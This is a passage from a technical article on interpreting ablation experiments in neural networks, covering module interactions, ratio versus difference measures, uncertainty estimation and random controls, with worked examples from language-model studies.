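The linear model cannot represent the interaction at any removal rate. With 10% removed, it predicts a loss of 6 points from removing both A and B, when the true loss is 30. With 50% removed, it predicts that loss correctly but also predicts a loss of 15 from removing A alone, when the true loss is 0. A linear model can also predict most random ablations well and still be wrong about one pair of substitutes, because few of the random sets contain both. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model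 is the wrong form for a network with strong interactions, but defend it because it predicts well in practice. A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 42% of the variance, so interactions could explain much of the rest.

With a few modules, the remedy is to add a term $w_{ij}x_ix_j$ for each pair. Ten modules need 45 such terms, but 2,306 filters would need about 2.7 million.

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) give an example of a close linear fit that misses backup. They asked ten models to name the main object in a picture and blocked individual attention heads from reading the image. This revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score. But a linear model fitted to ablations of many heads explained over 77% of the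 variance on average in every model.

The researchers then scaled the score so that it was 0 with every head blocked and 1 with none blocked. They ranked the heads by coefficient and counted how many top heads it took to raise the score from 0 to above 0.8, and how many they had to block to lower it from 1 to below 0.2. If contributions added up, the two counts would be equal, because a set that scores 0.8 by itself would leave 0.2 when removed. Lowering the score took considerably more heads, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The top heads could produce most of the score alone, but the other heads could still produce much of it without them. This is a positive interaction between the two groups, which the researchers attribute to redundant heads.

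### Testing pair lesions on known roles

Nobody knows the true roles of the components in a trained network, so it is hard to check whether any of these methods recovers them. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a synthetic system of 24 components with roles fixed in advance. Three were critical. Three pairs were redundant, so either member could do the job, and three pairs were complementary, so both members had to be present. Two more pairs each had a working component and an idle duplicate that could replace it. The remaining five components did little or nothing.

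Tomaszewski measured all 24 single lesions, 56 of the 276 possible pair lesions, and eight substitutions of one component for another. A model fitted to these results then predicted the effects of lesions left out of the fitting, including at least one redundant and one complementary pair held back on purpose. The experiment used 20 versions of the system.

Single lesions alone identified the critical components perfectly. They could not identify redundant pairs, because adding up single effects implies zero interaction for every pair. The model with pair lesions predicted the correct sign of the interaction for 58 of the 60 redundant pairs, but for only 18.3% of complementary pairs, which is well below chance. Tomaszewski leaves the reason open.

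The failure came from predicting pairs from a sample. Tomaszewski confirmed that every complementary pair had a negative interaction when both members were removed, so measuring all 276 pairs would have found the complementary ones.

A further experiment tested whether the predictions help with decisions. Given six pairs of components, the task was to switch off the pair that would change the system's output least. The figures below are the average regret, where 0 is the best available choice and 1 is the worst:

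| Type of decision | Adding single effects | Model fitted with pair lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Involves redundant pairs | 0.329 | 0.012 |
| Involves complementary pairs | 0.522 | 0.561 |
| Other pairs | 0.006 | 0.211 |

The two methods did not differ significantly overall. Most pairs in this system hardly interact, and for those, simple addition is more accurate than a model that must estimate interactions from limited data. The fitted model helped only where components could replace each other.

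In a separate test, raising the number of pair lesions from 4 to 56 cut the average prediction error on unseen pairs from 0.034 to 0.015. Choosing pairs for their similar connections and correlated activity worked no better than choosing them at random. An engineer with only a handful of modules can avoid prediction by removing each pair in turn and measuring the effect.

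## Reporting individual effects, joint effects, ratios and absolute changes

Papers often summarize several ablations with a single ratio, such as "44 times as much". Such a ratio is easy to remember, but it depends heavily on its denominator, which in ablation studies is often a small number with a large error.

### Three ratios that are easy to confuse

Write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the individual effects of two modules and $J$ for their joint effect, as before. Ablation studies use at least three ratios, and each has a matching difference:

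| Name | Ratio | Matching difference |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ratio | $e_A / e_B$ | $e_A - e_B$ |
| Additivity ratio | $J / (e_A + e_B)$ | $J - e_A - e_B$, the interaction |
| Selectivity ratio | effect on the intended task / effect on other tasks | effect on the intended task − effect on other tasks |

A high value on one measure implies nothing about the others. For example, ablating one module can have ten times the effect of ablating its neighbour and still affect every task equally.

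The importance ratio is unstable when B has a small effect. If A's effect is 3 points, the ratio is 30 when B's effect is 0.1 points and 15 when it is 0.2, yet few tests could detect that difference in B's effect. The ratio is also ambiguous when effects can be negative, since it is 2 both for two helpful modules with effects of 4 and 2 and for two harmful modules with effects of −4 and −2.

An additivity ratio above 1 normally means a positive interaction. For the eleven heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, it is 1.30 / 0.67, or 1.9. In the first two-module example, the ratio is undefined because the individual effects, −2 and 2, sum to 0, although removing both modules lowered performance by 20 points. In the static test of the robot controller DCDP, the ratio is 4.10 / −0.22, or about −19, which has no useful meaning. When the numerator and denominator are both negative, a ratio above 1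 means a negative interaction. For the two units in the small digit classifier described earlier, the ratio is −5.16 / −3.59, or 1.4, which looks like backup, but the interaction is −1.57.

The selectivity ratio is unstable for highly selective modules, because removing one should barely affect other tasks, which makes the denominator small. Suppose that removing a module costs its intended task 20 points. If other tasks lose 0.1 points, the ratio is 200, and if they gain 0.1 points, it is −200. The difference between the two losses changes only from 19.9 to 20.1 points.

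### Language neurons and a ratio of 44

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* relies heavily on selectivity ratios. Its researchers tested six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they found the 0.1% of neurons that seemed to support it most. They replaced those neurons' activations with the activations from a version of the problem that has a different answer, then measured accuracy on every other task. These are the average drops in percentage points, with the differences added:

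| Neurons removed | Drop in own domain | Drop in other domains | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.46 | 44.3 | 19.9 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.01 | 10.6 | 29.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.14 | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 1.99 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

Language neurons appear four times as selective as formal reasoning neurons when measured by the ratio, but formal reasoning ranks first when measured by the difference. Physical and social reasoning have almost the same ratio, even though removing the physical reasoning neurons does twice as much damage in their own domain as removing the social reasoning neurons does in theirs. The effect for social reasoning was also not statistically significant (p = 0.074), which can't be seen from its ratio of 4.0.

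Rounding alone can change the largest ratio considerably. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one of the six models, the supplementary results list drops of 19.6 and 0.4 for language neurons and a ratio of 49. A value printed as 0.4 could be anything from 0.35 to 0.45, so the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from about 43 to 56.

The choice of replacement value matters more. With each neuron's mean as the replacement, the same model drops 6.2 points on language tasks and 0.6 on other tasks, a ratio of 10.3. Most of the change in the ratio comes from the smaller drop on language tasks, but the extra 0.2-point drop on other tasks accounts for a factor of 1.5. With zero as the replacement, the ratio is 12.1. Language neurons are selective under all three methods, but the ratio is 49 under only one of them.

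Ratios and differences can also move in opposite directions. The researchers repeated the test on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with larger and smaller groups of neurons:

| Share of neurons removed | Drop in own domain | Drop in other domains | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.16 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.04 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.20 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.64 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

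As the groups grow, the ratio falls to a fifth of its first value while the difference nearly doubles. The researchers reasonably infer from the falling ratio that the most specialised neurons rank highest. But someone who wanted to disable a domain would also need to know that removing 5% of neurons lowers performance in other domains by almost 17 points. Neither the ratio nor the difference shows this, so a report should give both the drop in the target domain and the drop in the others.

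Readers need to know how a paper averages its results, because two legitimate averages can give different ratios. The headline result, averaged over all domains, is a drop of 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains, a ratio of 10.3. This average counts every pair of tasks equally, and 20 of the 46 tasks are formal reasoning tasks, so formal reasoning supplies 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain. Giving each domain equal weight changes the drops to 19.1 and 2.4 points and the ratio to about 8.

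### Interaction depends on the scale

Suppose a model gets 1% of questions wrong when intact, 2% without module A, 10% without module B, and 20% without both. In percentage points, the individual effects are 1 and 9 and the joint effect is 19. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the individual effects, which is 9, so by that measure the modules seem to partly back each other up.

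But removing A doubles the error rate whether or not B is present, from 1% to 2% with B and from 10% to 20% without it. Removing B multiplies the error rate by ten, with or without A. Measured as ratios of error rates, the two modules' effects don't interact. We would expect this from two independent filters, where A catches half of all errors and B catches nine-tenths of those that reach it.

The interaction can even have opposite signs on the two scales. If the error rate without both modules were 15%, the joint effect would be 14 points and the interaction +4. But removing A would double the error rate when B is present and multiply it by only 1.5 when B is absent. The effect of removing A would therefore be larger without B when measured in percentage points, but smaller when measured as a ratio.

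The right scale depends on the question. If a person has to correct every wrong answer, percentage points are appropriate because the number of additional errors determines the extra work. Ratios suit the question of whether two safeguards work independently. It's best to choose the scale before seeing the results, since an analyst who tries several can often find one that supports a preferred conclusion. Publishing all four scores lets readers check the results on other scales.

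A sign reversal is a stronger finding than an interaction because it doesn't depend on the scale. If A lowers the score when B is present and raises it when B is absent, this stays true under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. Such rescaling also preserves the ranking of individual effects, which depends only on which removal leaves the lowest score. This applies to rescaling the final averages, but changing how each question is scored before averaging can alter their order.

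### Floors and ceilings

If $f$ is the lowest accuracy a model can realistically get, the joint effect can't exceed $v(AB) - f$. When the individual effects add up to more than that, the interaction has to be negative, whatever the modules do.

Suppose a model scores 90% on a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing scores 25%. Removing either of two modules lowers the score to 30%, and removing both lowers it to 25%. The individual effects add up to 120 points, but the score could fall only 65 points before reaching the level of guessing. The interaction of 65 − 120 = −55 points may only mean that each removal had already brought the model close to guessing, although it looks like strong dependence between the modules.

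A model can score below chance. *Modular Cognitive Architecture* includes a comparison with GPT-2 small, a much weaker model than the others it tests. The paper counts an answer as correct only if the model solves both versions of a problem, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-2 scored between 3% and 9% on the three kinds of reasoning because it tended to give the same answer to both versions. It scored 77% on language. The researchers used GPT-2 only to see which neurons different tasks share. Ablating it would have been misleading, because removing language neurons could have lowered its reasoning scores by at most 9 points. The selectivity ratio could have been high simply because those scores were already so low. The six larger models averaged between 81% and 85% in every domain, which makes their drops easier to compare.

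A ceiling has the opposite effect. On a very easy test, the levelling off described earlier as one form of backup can make the interaction positive, even though a harder test may show that each module contributes something the other can't.

### How noise adds up

Each effect combines several scores, so its error is larger than that of any one score. Suppose the four scores have independent errors, each with standard error $s$. An individual or joint effect is the difference between two scores, and its standard error is

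$$\sqrt{s^2 + s^2} \approx 1.41\,s$$

The interaction uses all four scores, so its standard error is $\sqrt{4s^2} = 2s$. With 500 questions and accuracy near 80%, $s$ is about 1.8 points, so the 95% interval is ±5.0 points for an individual effect and ±7.0 points for an interaction. Measuring an interaction as precisely as an individual effect takes twice as many questions.

The errors are smaller if every version of the model answers the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting the two scores on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences. This paired analysis removes the noise that comes from some questions being harder for every version. Miller covers comparisons between two models, but the same method extends to an interaction. For each question $i$, with $s_i(\cdot)$ as the score on that question, calculate

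$$d_i = s_i(A) + s_i(B) - s_i(AB) - s_i(\text{none})$$

The average of $d_i$ is the interaction, and its standard error is the standard deviation of $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions. If each state's score has a standard error of $s$ and every pair of states has a correlation of 0.5 across questions, pairing reduces the standard error of an effect from $1.41s$ to $s$ and that of an interaction from $2s$ to $1.41s$.

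These formulas assume that the questions are independent. If a test asks ten questions about each video, a model that misunderstands one video may get all ten wrong. Treating each video as a cluster corrects for this. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies standard corrections to evaluation results.

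To support a claim that two modules don't interact, an analyst can decide in advance which interactions would be too small to matter, such as anything within ±2 points, and then check that the whole interval for the interaction falls inside those bounds. A wide interval that includes zero is not evidence for the claim. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses equivalence bounds of this kind to test whether a model's behaviour has changed.

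Scores also vary with the random seed used in training, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Two seeds can produce networks that divide the work differently among their modules, and adding test questions doesn't reduce this variation. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, and each of the four states is a separately retrained model. With one run per state, seed variation alone gives the interaction a standard error of 4 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take 16 runs per state. When the ablations are done on an already trained network, the analyst should calculate the interaction separately in several networks trained with different seeds, then report the average and the spread.

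### Intervals for ratios

A bootstrap is a common way to get an interval for a ratio. The analyst draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates all the scores and the ratio. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios gives the interval. The analyst should keep each question's results from all four states together and, if the questions come in clusters, draw whole clusters.

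This works only if the denominator is clearly different from zero. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, tested several methods on simulated data and found that the ordinary bootstrap can give intervals that are much too narrow when the denominator is close to zero. Franz's rule of thumb is to use the ordinary bootstrap only if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its value.

Fieller's method works in either case. If $\rho$ is the correct ratio of a numerator $y$ to a denominator $x$, then $y - \rho x$ should be zero apart from noise. The method therefore keeps every value of $\rho$ for which $y - \rho x$ is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the denominator is clearly different from zero, the kept values form an ordinary interval. Otherwise they have no upper or lower limit, and the method may exclude only a few values or none. Franz calls this result discomforting but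 says it follows directly from asking for a ratio when the denominator could be zero.

Franz warns that reporting a ratio only when its confidence interval is bounded can make the stated confidence level badly wrong. An analyst who planned to report a ratio should report it either way and label the interval "unbounded" where necessary. Franz also advises against calculating a ratio for each item and averaging the results, because a few items with tiny denominators can dominate the average.

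### Two parts of an agent's memory

*LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test of these methods. It gives a language-model agent a fixed-size memory with one "Common" part and eight "Delta" parts. The Common part is meant to hold what the agent has established, such as which drawers are empty. The Delta parts are meant to hold competing guesses, such as where a missing object might be. At each step the agent receives four tokens from Common and eight from Delta, along with the current observation.

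The researchers tested each version on 200 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. One row of their table, "w/o Belief Input", takes all twelve memory tokens away from the agent, so it removes both parts:

| Version | Success within 50 actions (%) | Drop | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and Delta | 95.5 | | |
| Without Common | 93.5 | 2.0 | −2.5 to 6.5 |
| Without Delta | 90.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 to 10.0 |
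| Without either | 82.0 | 13.5 | 7.4 to 19.6 |

Ding and colleagues give no intervals for these results, so the intervals here come from treating each score as an independent success rate over 200 tasks. The interaction is 13.5 − 2.0 − 5.0 = 6.5 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 14.5. The positive estimate suggests backup, meaning that either part can do much of the other's work, but the interval includes zero, so the results don't establish it.

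The ratios are even less certain. Delta's effect is 2.5 times Common's, but Fieller's method excludes only values between about −0.3 and 0.05. The additivity ratio is 13.5 / 7.0, or 1.9, and the method allows any value above 0.87 or below −13.7. The ratio of Delta's effect to Common's also depends on whether the other module is present. Starting from an agent with neither module, adding Delta gains 11.5 points and adding Common gains 8.5, so the ratio is 1.4 rather than 2.5. The difference between the two effects is 3.0 points in both comparisons, as it must be with two modules.

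All versions attempted the same 200 tasks, so paired results would be more precise. Even without them, we can calculate the range of possible p-values. The full version solved 191 tasks and the version without Common solved 187. The evidence that Common has an effect would be strongest if the version without it failed four tasks that the full version solved and solved none that the full version failed. Even then, an exact paired test gives p = 0.125, so the drop of 2.0 percentage points can't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For Delta, p could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.09, depending on how far the two versions' failures overlap. The joint effect is clear whatever the overlap.

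These calculations don't account for differences between training runs. Ding and colleagues retrained the agent for every row, apparently once each. In a separate experiment, the standard version trained without extra augmented data scored 94.0%, and a version with half as many memory tokens scored 92.0%. So ordinary changes to the set-up moved the score by about as much as removing Common did.

The size of the interaction also depends on the measure. For success within 30 actions, the additivity ratio is 12.5 / 7.5, or 1.7. For the average number of steps, removing Common adds 1.47, removing Delta adds 3.13, and removing both adds 5.22, so the ratio is 1.1. However, the test stops every failed attempt after 50 actions, which caps the number of steps.

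Ding and colleagues conclude that the drops support "complementary roles" for Common and Delta, but the positive interaction, if real, suggests that the roles overlap considerably. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the joint ablation removes tokens from the agent's input, while the paper describes the single ablations as changes within the architecture. Removing Common may also have changed how Delta works, because Delta's updates normally use Common's state.

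### Random controls

Any sufficiently large removal will damage a network, so a drop in score doesn't by itself show that a module has a special role. A random control removes the same amount from elsewhere in the network. For a group of neurons, this means choosing the same number of neurons at random from the same layers and replacing their outputs in the same way. The joint ablation needs its own control, as large as both modules combined. Removing two random sets, each matched to one module, separately and then together also shows how much interaction comes from general damage.

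*Modular Cognitive Architecture* compares the effect of removing each domain's neurons with that of removing equally sized groups from other domains. This is a good test of whether the domains differ, but the groups are not random, since the researchers chose them for their importance to other tasks. A random control would help interpret the 0.46-point loss that removing language neurons causes in other domains. If removing random neurons causes a similar loss, it probably reflects general damage, but if it causes no loss, the other domains may depend slightly on language neurons.

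For retrained models, the equivalent control replaces a module with an unstructured one of the same size. Ding and colleagues did this by training LAMB with twelve ordinary memory tokens instead of the two-part design. That version succeeded on only 51.5% of tasks, compared with 82.0% for the version with no memory input. The unstructured memory made the model perform worse, so the 44-point gap between this control and the full version overstates how much the two-part memory adds.

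*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for controls in which the analyst knows there is nothing to find. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Testing many pairs of modules for interactions carries the same risk. Ten modules have 45 pairs, so about two would pass a 5% test by chance even if none interacted. A simple correction is to divide 5% by 45 and require p below 0.0011 for each pair.

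The paper's simplest control is the same network with random weights. This is less useful for ablation, because such a network scores near chance and ablation can barely lower its score. Ablating random sets of components in the trained network is more informative. A test needs few random sets, because the smallest possible p-value with $B$ sets is $1/(B+1)$, which is just below 0.05 for 20 sets.

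### A completed example

The table below reports invented results for a model that answers questions about videos, with an image encoder and a sound encoder. The main test has 2,000 questions about events that a viewer could both see and hear. A second test has 2,000 questions about colour, and the sound encoder shouldn't affect scores on it. Each question concerns a different video, so the questions aren't clustered by video. The intervals for effects assume a correlation of 0.4 between any two states across questions, and those for ratios use Fieller's method.

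The last column separates published guidance from recommendations made here. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions, standard errors and paired differences, and Franz covers intervals for ratios. *Dead Salmons* recommends explicit controls and checks across seeds and types of intervention. Such reporting is still unusual in interpretability research. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that circuit-discovery studies seldom include estimates of uncertainty or stability.

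| Item | Result | 95% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal method | Encoder's output replaced by its mean over training videos, in every state | | Recommended here |
| Score, both encoders | 84.0% | 82.4 to 85.6 | All four scores: recommended here. Intervals: Miller |
| Score, image only | 80.0% | 78.2 to 81.8 | As above |
| Score, sound only | 78.0% | 76.2 to 79.8 | As above |
| Score, neither | 52.0% | 49.8 to 54.2 | As above |
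| Individual effect, image | 84.0 − 78.0 = 6.0 | 4.1 to 7.9 | Paired interval: Miller |
| Individual effect, sound | 84.0 − 80.0 = 4.0 | 2.2 to 5.8 | As above |
| Joint effect | 84.0 − 52.0 = 32.0 | 29.9 to 34.1 | Reporting it: recommended here. Paired interval: Miller |
| Interaction | 32.0 − 6.0 − 4.0 = 22.0 | 19.1 to 24.9 | Recommended here |
| Importance ratio, image to sound | 6.0 / 4.0 = 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.6 | Showing the denominator: recommended here. Interval: Franz |
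| Additivity ratio | 32.0 / 10.0 = 3.2 | 2.5 to 4.6 | As above |
| Effect of removing sound on colour questions | 88.3 − 88.0 = 0.3 | −1.3 to 1.9 | Paired interval: Miller |
| Selectivity ratio, sound | 4.0 / 0.3 = 13.3 | Unbounded: above 1.9 or below −2.9 | Showing the denominator: recommended here. Interval: Franz |
| Selectivity difference, sound | 4.0 − 0.3 = 3.7 | 1.3 to 6.1 | Recommended here |
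| Average drop from 20 random sets of units, matched in size to image, sound and both | 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9 (largest single drop 1.9) | | Explicit control: *Dead Salmons*. Matching the size: recommended here |
| Interaction in five separately trained models | 19, 21, 22, 23 and 25 | 19.2 to 24.8 for the mean | *Dead Salmons* |

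## What ablations have shown in models built from modules

Few published studies of modular models report all four scores needed to calculate an interaction. Most remove a group of parts at once, such as the experts that handle one language, and compare the damage with that from removing a random group of the same size. This is a joint ablation of the parts, but it removes only one group at a time, so it can't show whether that group's effect depends on other groups.

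### Expert families in Command A+

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether the experts in Command A+ form functional modules. Command A+ is a language model from the company Cohere with 218 billion parameters. At each layer, its router chooses 8 of 128 experts for each token, and one further expert is always active. The test had five steps:

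1. The researchers ran labelled texts through the model and recorded how much weight the router gave each expert.
2. For each of six subjects, they chose the 16 experts that the router favoured most strongly for that subject compared with other text. They fixed these six "families" and their expected roles before ablating anything.
3. They ablated one family by setting its experts' router scores to minus infinity at every layer. The router then chose the next-best experts and rescaled their weights.
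4. They measured how much the model's loss rose on the family's own subject and on other subjects.
5. They repeated the ablation with about ten random sets of 16 experts.

Each token still passes through eight experts after this kind of ablation. The replacement value is therefore the output of the substitutes, so the test measures only what a family contributes beyond what the substitutes provide.

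A family counted as a module if it met two conditions. Its effect on its own subject had to exceed the average for random sets by more than two standard deviations, and its largest effect on another subject could be at most a third as big. The researchers applied this rule to the measured values, then applied a stricter version that used the unfavourable ends of the 95% intervals. These are the increases in loss:

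| Family | Own subject (95% interval) | Limit from random sets | Largest effect on another subject | Passes on measured values | Passes strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73 to 1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | yes | yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23 to 1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | yes, by 0.002 | no |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59 to 0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | no | no |
| Maths | 0.37 (0.33 to 0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | yes | no |
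| Code | 0.49 (0.39 to 0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) | no, by 0.009 | no |
| General reasoning | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | 0.19 | | no | no |

Only the Arabic family passed both versions. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49, so the model became as uncertain as if it were choosing among 49 equally likely tokens instead of about 8.

The random control eliminated only one of the six families, general reasoning, although the paper's title says that apparent modularity "mostly dissolves". Ablating any of the other five did clearly more damage than ablating random sets of experts, so the experts in those families matter. Four of the five failed because the damage wasn't reliably confined to their own subject.

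The maths family's selectivity ratio is 0.37 / 0.08, or about 4.6, which is higher than the Arabic family's 4.2. It failed the strict version because its intervals are wide relative to its small effects. That failure alone would be weak evidence against a maths module. But when the researchers measured accuracy instead of loss, removing the family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on maths problems and 11 on a general test, which is far from selective. These accuracy figures are rough too, since they come from 25 and 80 questions.

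Other conclusions changed with the measurement. The Spanish family looked selective on one set of passages, but on Wikipedia articles, removing it also made the model worse at Arabic. Removing the code family did not change the model's accuracy on 60 programming problems, but it raised the loss on the text of those problems by 1.29 and on the text of maths problems by 0.62.

The main tests used a version of the model compressed to 4-bit weights. At full precision, Arabic was again the only family to pass the strict version, with an effect of 1.81. Spanish now narrowly failed on the measured values as well.

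The design leaves some doubt about both the Arabic result and the failures. The table compares languages only with other languages and capabilities only with other capabilities, so the result for the Arabic family doesn't account for any harm to maths or code. Salomone and colleagues also appear to identify experts by number and mask the same numbers at every layer. Expert 30 in one layer is a different network from expert 30 in the next, so families chosen separately at each layer might be more selective.

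To check their method, the researchers applied it to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in which earlier work had found separate experts for languages and tasks. The method found the same separation, but the reported result is about which experts the router chooses, so it doesn't show that the ablation test would identify a known module.

The researchers never removed two families together. The Arabic result is enough without such a test if the claim is only that the intact model relies on those experts for Arabic. The failures are harder to interpret, because the general reasoning family could be unimportant or other experts could be compensating for its removal. Masking up to 32 of the most widely shared experts lowered accuracy on the general test by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse, which gives some support to the second explanation. The Spanish and Arabic families also share two experts.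 Removing only the 14 experts unique to the Spanish family would test whether the shared pair caused the harm to Arabic.

### When removing one expert does little

The families in the Command A+ test were chosen from routing records. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, which Salomone and colleagues cite, tested whether such records can predict the effect of an ablation. Engineers often assume they can when they shrink a model by deleting its least-used experts.

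The researchers examined OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They ranked experts by four statistics: how often the router chose an expert, the average weight it gave that expert when chosen, and the average size and variability of the expert's output. At each of 200 token positions, they set the output of the highest-ranked active expert to zero and measured the loss, then did the same for the lowest-ranked one. If a statistic identifies important experts, removing the highest-ranked expert should increase the loss more.

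None of the four statistics reliably predicted the damage in any of the 60 comparisons, which covered five layers in each model, though the intervals were wide enough to allow small effects. An alternative measure, the weight the router gave an expert for that particular token, weakly predicted the damage at one layer, OLMoE's last.

Engmann and colleagues then removed several experts at once in OLMoE, which uses eight experts per token. At the layers tested in the first two-thirds of the network, removing the seven with the highest weights raised the average loss by less than 0.083. At the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 and removing seven raised it by 0.431.

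They attribute the small early effects to redundancy. If so, the eighth expert or other parts of the network must have compensated for the seven removed experts. If the seven had mainly compensated for one another, removing them together would have done much more damage. Experts in the early layers may also contribute little at any one position. Removing one expert changed the layer's output 41 times as much at the last layer as at the first.

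We can't calculate an interaction for the last layer from these experiments either. Removing five more experts added 0.276 to the loss, less per expert than removing the first two. But the researchers removed experts in order of weight, so we would expect the later ones to matter less even if the experts worked independently.

Single experts can have large effects in other models. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), silencing one expert cut the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This is a selected example, and the expert had the highest weight at its layer for that prompt. Averaged over prompts, removals at the first layer had the largest effect, whereas in OLMoE the first layer was among those where removals barely mattered.

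*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) uses attribution instead of removal to argue that OLMoE's experts have specific roles. It reports that an expert labelled with a role was usually the largest contributor to a matching word, or among the eight largest in its layer. The top-eight criterion is easy to meet. OLMoE uses only eight experts per token and the rest contribute nothing, so any active expert that contributes positively to the word is automatically in the top eight. The control is more informative. On prompts written for other experts, the router didn't choose the labelled expert in 80% of cases. Neither result shows whether the model could do without that expert.

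### Removing most of the experts together

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) compared two mixture-of-experts models with the same architecture and training data. Each had 128 experts per layer, one of them always active, and used eight per token. In the standard model, the router could choose any experts for any token. In the EMO model, the router first chose a pool of experts for each document, and every token in that document had to use experts from the pool. The pool size varied at random during training so that the model would learn to work with groups of different sizes.

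The researchers then kept only the experts that the router favoured for a subject, such as biology, and removed the rest:

| Experts kept | Accuracy lost by EMO (points) | Accuracy lost by standard model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 | about 10 |
| 12.5% | about 3 | about 15 |

Keeping random experts instead soon reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. So the choice of experts matters a great deal when most are missing, though Engmann and colleagues found it hardly mattered when they removed a few at one layer.

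The standard model's 15-point drop on MMLU may understate the damage, because its score had little room to fall further. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing gives 25%. The intact standard model scores only 42.4%, and the drop leaves it at about 27%.

EMO's advantage comes with a small tradeoff. With all experts present, it scored 0.4 points higher than the standard model on MMLU but 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four groups of tests.

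This experiment is almost the reverse of the Command A+ test. Wang, Bhagia and Min tested whether one group of experts is sufficient by removing everything else, while Salomone and colleagues tested whether a group is necessary by removing only that group. Running both tests on the same model would show whether groups of experts can substitute for one another.

### Attention and linear-time layers in hybrid models

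An attention layer compares each token with the tokens before it, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Hybrid language models combine attention with components whose computation grows in proportion to length. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed each type of component from two small hybrids.

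Qwen3.5-0.8B interleaves 18 linear-time layers with 6 attention layers. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 blocks, each with a linear-time path and an attention path side by side. In Qwen, the researchers skipped whole layers, including the feed-forward network in each. In Falcon, they set only the chosen path's output to zero, so the effects are not comparable between the two models.

| Model | Components removed | MMLU accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
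|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | none | 48.9 | 7.6 |
| | all linear-time | 25.0 | 268,337 |
| | all attention | 21.4 | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | none | 56.8 | 5.6 |
| | all linear-time | 22.4 | 295 |
| | all attention | 22.8 | 17.7 |

Borobia and colleagues never removed both types completely in the same test. Doing so would have skipped every layer in Qwen but left the feed-forward networks running in Falcon.

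Joint ablation would have revealed little on MMLU. The two individual effects add up to about 51 points in Qwen and 68 in Falcon, which is more than either model's entire score. Since a score can't fall below zero, the joint effect would have to be smaller than that sum, making the interaction negative whether or not the modules affect each other. Loss has more room to change. In Falcon, it rose by 3.96 without the linear-time paths and by 1.15 without attention, so removing both should raise it by 5.11 if the paths don't interact.

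The paper's main conclusions don't depend on that test. Both types are necessary in the intact models, since removing either one reduces MMLU accuracy to about the level of guessing. Removing the linear-time components also has the larger effect on loss, and with only two modules an interaction can't change their order. In Qwen, however, this compares removing 18 layers with removing 6, so the number of layers may explain part of the difference.

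In Qwen, removing the six attention layers did more damage than removing six random layers when the first layer, a linear-time layer, was left in place. Removing attention gave a perplexity of 625, while the four random draws that spared the first layer averaged only 350. These four draws are the fairer comparison because removing attention always spares the first layer too. A fifth draw included the first layer and gave 204,370. It raised the average of all five draws to 41,154, about 66 times the attention result, which would suggest that the attention layers are unusually easy to do without. Borobia and colleagues acknowledge the high variance and recommend caution.

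The same problem affects the comparison with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary transformer from the same family. Removing six random layers multiplied its perplexity by about 641,000 on average, compared with about 5,400 for the hybrid, and the researchers suggest that the hybrid tolerates damage better. But the hybrid's average would be about 46 without the draw that included the first layer, so these averages can't support a precise ratio between the models.

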